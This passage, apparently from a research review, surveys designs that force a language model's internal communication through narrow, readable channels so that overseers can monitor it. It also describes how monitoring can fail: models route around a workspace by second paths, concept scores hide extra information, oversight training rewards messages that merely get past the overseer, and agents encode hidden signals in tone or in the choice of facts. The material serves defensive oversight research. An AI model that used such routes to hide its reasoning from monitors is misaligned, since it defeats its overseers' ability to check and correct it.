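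Two designs from 2026 add workspaces to pretrained models. *HiCI* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides a long text into segments, summarises each in eight slots, and combines the summaries into four global slots that every segment can read. This adds 4–5% to the model's parameters. On texts of 8,000 tokens, LLaMA-2-7B had a perplexity of 6.93 with HiCI, compared with 7.14 with an earlier method of extending the context. Removing the global slots raised HiCI's perplexity to 7.04. Versions with three or seven global slots (and five or nine local ones) scored 6.98 and 6.96, so four was the best number tested, by a small margin.

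In *MANAR*, Jahshan, Ben Ishay and Yavits (2026) replace attention with a layer that retrieves learned concepts from a memory and combines them with the input into a fixed number of vectors. Each token reads these vectors and a window of nearby tokens. The researchers copied the attention weights of RoBERTa, a model that analyses text but doesn't generate it, into such layers and trained the result briefly. With the number of vectors set to 64, the converted model averaged 83.5% on GLUE, a set of language tests, compared with 83.4% for the original. A single layer ran 14.8 times as fast as ordinary attention on 4,096 tokens.

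In either design, an overseer who monitored only the workspace could miss information. HiCI generates new tokens with ordinary full attention, and the model can run without the workspace. In MANAR, the local window reaches about 64 tokens in each direction, so information could cross a 512-token text in nine layers without entering the workspace. The workspace slots aren't necessarily narrow or readable either. Each HiCI slot is a vector expanded from a shorter one to the width of the residual stream, and it can hold much more than a word. These workspaces exist to handle long inputs efficiently, and neither study tested whether a person could understand their contents.

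### Who does the computing?

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) shows that a model can have a shared workspace and barely use it. The researchers trained small models with four modules that broadcast messages to one another through the workspace. In one version, a single module could read all the facts, and the output could draw on the workspace directly. Two such models answered every test question correctly. When the researchers erased everything the modules received from the workspace, 2,017 of 2,048 answers were still correct. An overseer who watched the messages between modules would have learned little about how these models reached their answers.

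He and Wu's main model, with 6.9 million parameters, closes these gaps. One module reads only who holds each object, another reads only where each person is, and the workspace has no direct path to the output. To answer "Where is the football?", the first module has to pass the holder's identity to the second. The model answers 98% of such questions correctly, and switching off the workspace lowers accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points.

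This proves that the model needs the channel, but the first module might be sending a name or the finished answer. To find out, He and Wu copied a message from one input into another. The first input places Jeff in the room with the football and Bill in the hospital. The second gives Bill the football and places him in the kitchen. When the second input's message replaces the first's, the answer reveals what the receiving module does:

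- "room" if it ignores the message
- "kitchen" if it repeats an answer that the sender worked out
- "hospital" if it takes the name Bill from the message and looks up his location in its own memory

The main models gave the third kind of answer in 97% of cases. But the division of work depended on training. Two models had the same architecture, in which the sender could read both sets of facts, and differed only in their training data. One relayed the sender's answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the other combined the message with the receiver's own facts in all 512.

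An overseer who reads "kitchen" in the channel sees the conclusion, but one who reads "Bill" sees only one input to it, because the receiving module adds the rest internally. A harmful plan could likewise consist of messages that each look harmless, so an overseer may have to look inside the modules too.

He and Wu also tested two models with a second route between the modules. Copying a message from another input into the workspace changed 76 answers to the combined kind in one model and 134 in the other, which suggests that both models used the workspace. Yet when it was erased, the first model lost only 22 of 512 correct answers and the second only 6. Developers who test a channel only by switching it off can therefore miss traffic that a second route can replace.

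### Limiting what attention writes

Instead of adding a workspace, developers can limit how much information moves along the existing routes. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, did this in small vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and give each patch its own residual stream. The model turns the output Δ of every attention head into a noisy vector z, then decodes z and adds the result to the stream. Training minimises

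L = L_class + β Σ KL(q(z | Δ) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term is the classification error. The second adds up, over all heads and patches, how far the distribution of z departs from pure noise, which is an upper bound on the information z carries about Δ. A larger β penalizes communication more heavily.

Without attention, the model classified 69.2% of images correctly, compared with 78.2% for an ordinary vision transformer. Allowing about one nat (1.44 bits) of information for every ten patches, or only about 28 bits per 196-patch image, raised accuracy by one to two points. Allowing one nat per patch added about two more points.

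At the highest penalty for sending messages that Murphy examined in detail, only one of the 36 heads remained active, and it seemed to detect repetition. When Murphy pasted copies of a patch elsewhere in the image, the head's signal grew with the number of copies. Murphy could still examine each head when four were active, but at a low penalty all 36 sent messages and were much harder to interpret.

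The bottlenecks lowered accuracy by about one point even when communication carried no penalty, and each level of restriction requires training a separate model. *Transformers as Communication Systems*, the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, extends the method to self-supervised learning.

This design meets the first condition for information that moves between positions, because every attention write passes through a bottleneck. The stream within each position is as wide as before. The bottleneck would probably reduce performance more in a language model than in an image model. You can often tell a lot about an image from a single patch, but a language model without attention could predict the next word only from the current one.

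### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first works out which named concepts apply to an input and then makes its prediction from these concepts alone. A bird classifier, for example, might identify the species from concepts such as "red wings" and "short beak". An overseer can read the concepts and edit one to see how the prediction changes.

Most such models have been small classifiers with few concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling, a language model whose bottleneck has more than 100,000 concepts. Having more concepts makes the model more expressive, but a layer that large isn't narrow in itself. At 16 bits each, 100,000 concept scores would take 1.6 million bits, far more than a residual vector. The layer restricts information only if few concepts are active at a time and their strengths can take few values.

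Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, also point out that a score can predict its concept accurately and still carry other information. For example, a "red" score could be 0.91 for fire engines and 0.92 for apples. An overseer would read "red" both times, while the next layer could use the difference to tell the objects apart. They propose penalizing, during training, any information in a score that isn't about its concept.

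Another remedy is to restrict the channel's format. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that must choose their internal representations from a fixed list of codes, which leaves no decimals to hide information in. So far, researchers have tested these mainly on small language models. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses ordinary language as the bottleneck for image classification. The classifier learns from finished captions, independently of the captioner, so its training can't teach the captioner to encode the label in them.

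Concept bottlenecks often reduce accuracy because they discard useful information that no defined concept covers. Some designs therefore add an unlabelled side channel and train it to contain nothing about the named concepts. This recovers accuracy but is bad for oversight, because the side channel can carry information that nobody thought to name.

### Removing a capability

An overseer can also control a modular system by removing a part. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to choose during training which part of a network learns from which data. For each example, a mask blocks some of the gradients, which determine how the weights change. If texts on virology update only one module, most of what the model learns from them should end up in that module.

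Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, applied this to language models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Each MLP block has a large core and several small modules for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. The block's output is

h_out = Σᵢ mᵢEᵢ(h_in)

Here Eᵢ is the core or one of the modules, and mᵢ is 1 if Eᵢ is switched on and 0 if it isn't. The virology module could be switched on only for trusted users.

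The researchers measured performance as the fraction of an ordinary model's training compute that would produce the same loss. A small model trained on children's stories scored 0.99 on stories about alien encounters, whose module was on, and 0.61 on stories about deadlines, whose module was off. A model that had never seen stories about deadlines scored 0.65 on them. The modular model's general performance was 0.94, slightly below the 0.96 for models trained on filtered data.

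One training run replaced five, and larger models separated the subjects more clearly. Brief retraining on a removed subject taught a model with 800 million parameters about as little as it taught a model that had never seen the subject. Roland and colleagues expect longer training to teach both models some of it.

The separation isn't complete. In the 800-million-parameter model, half of the batches on the special subjects also updated the core, which improved the model's performance on these subjects but left more knowledge outside the modules. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that the original method also lets some restricted knowledge into other weights, and that directly masking the weight updates reduces this leak.

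*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move hazardous knowledge into a set of removable experts after a mixture-of-experts model's original training. Texts on hazardous subjects update only the removable experts. General texts train the other experts while the removable ones are switched off, so the hazardous knowledge already in the other experts gradually decays.

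These methods neither need nor create a narrow channel. All the modules still add their outputs to one shared stream, so an overseer knows which modules are running but not what they communicate. The methods also depend on labelled text. Developers can label virology text and send it to one module, but a tendency to deceive users has no specific subject matter and could develop anywhere in the model.

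### Sparse weights

Weight-sparse transformers have parts that are easier to understand. Training forces most of their weights to zero, so each component connects to only a few others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compared such models with ordinary ones that predicted text about equally well. On a set of simple tasks, the smallest circuit that could perform the task was about 16 times smaller in the sparse models. Removing just that circuit severely impaired performance, so the rest of the network couldn't easily compensate.

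*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that researchers could also explain what a substantial fraction of the remaining individual weights do, which isn't true of ordinary models. The sparse models had fewer active entries in their residual streams. Sparsity therefore makes the shared channel narrower and the weights easier to interpret, although nothing limits what the active entries can carry.

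The paper describes these models as retaining "some language modeling capability", and the tasks with known circuits are simple. One way to apply the method to an existing model is to train a sparse model alongside it, with linear maps that translate between their activations. An overseer could then study the sparse model as a guide to the existing one, but would have to trust that the maps are accurate.

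### Performance and hidden codes

The main objection to a narrow channel is that it makes the model worse, and training will then teach the model to bypass the channel or send information through it in code. The evidence on performance is encouraging at first sight. Five slots worked better than unrestricted communication in the bouncing-ball task, and replacing RoBERTa's attention with a workspace did not reduce its performance. Wider residual streams have brought only modest gains in language models, which suggests that some narrowing might do little harm.

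But most of the designs that kept their performance also had a second route for information. RoBERTa had its local windows, HiCI its full attention, and Roland and colleagues' modules a shared stream. Their results are therefore little help in estimating how much performance would be lost if everything had to pass through one narrow channel. When Murphy restricted every attention write, accuracy fell steadily as the limit tightened. The main model from He and Wu sends everything through its workspace and still answers nearly all its questions, but these concern worlds with only four objects, four people and four places.

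The evidence on evasion is mixed too. The models in which one module could read everything made almost no use of their workspace. But He and Wu trained eight others in which either the sender or the receiver could have computed the answer alone, and the modules used the channel anyway and combined their information in 97% of cases. So evasion isn't inevitable, but developers can't tell from a design whether it will happen.

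Codes may be harder to prevent than bypasses. In earlier experiments that He and Wu cite, artificial agents that learned to communicate used messages as codes for the answer. Oversight can add to the problem if developers train a model not to send messages the overseer would reject. This training rewards harmless messages, but it equally rewards any wording that gets past the overseer and still has the desired effect on the recipient.

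Among systems large enough for practical use, separate models that exchange only text come closest to meeting the three conditions. If they share no files or other connections, all their traffic is in the text. At 17 bits per token, a message needs almost 4,000 tokens to match the raw storage of one residual vector. These systems are weakest on readability, as in the card game where one agent's cheerful or gloomy tone revealed the count to its partner. The overseer could have another model rewrite each message in neutral language before delivery. That would remove a code based on tone, but not one based on which facts the sender chooses to mention.
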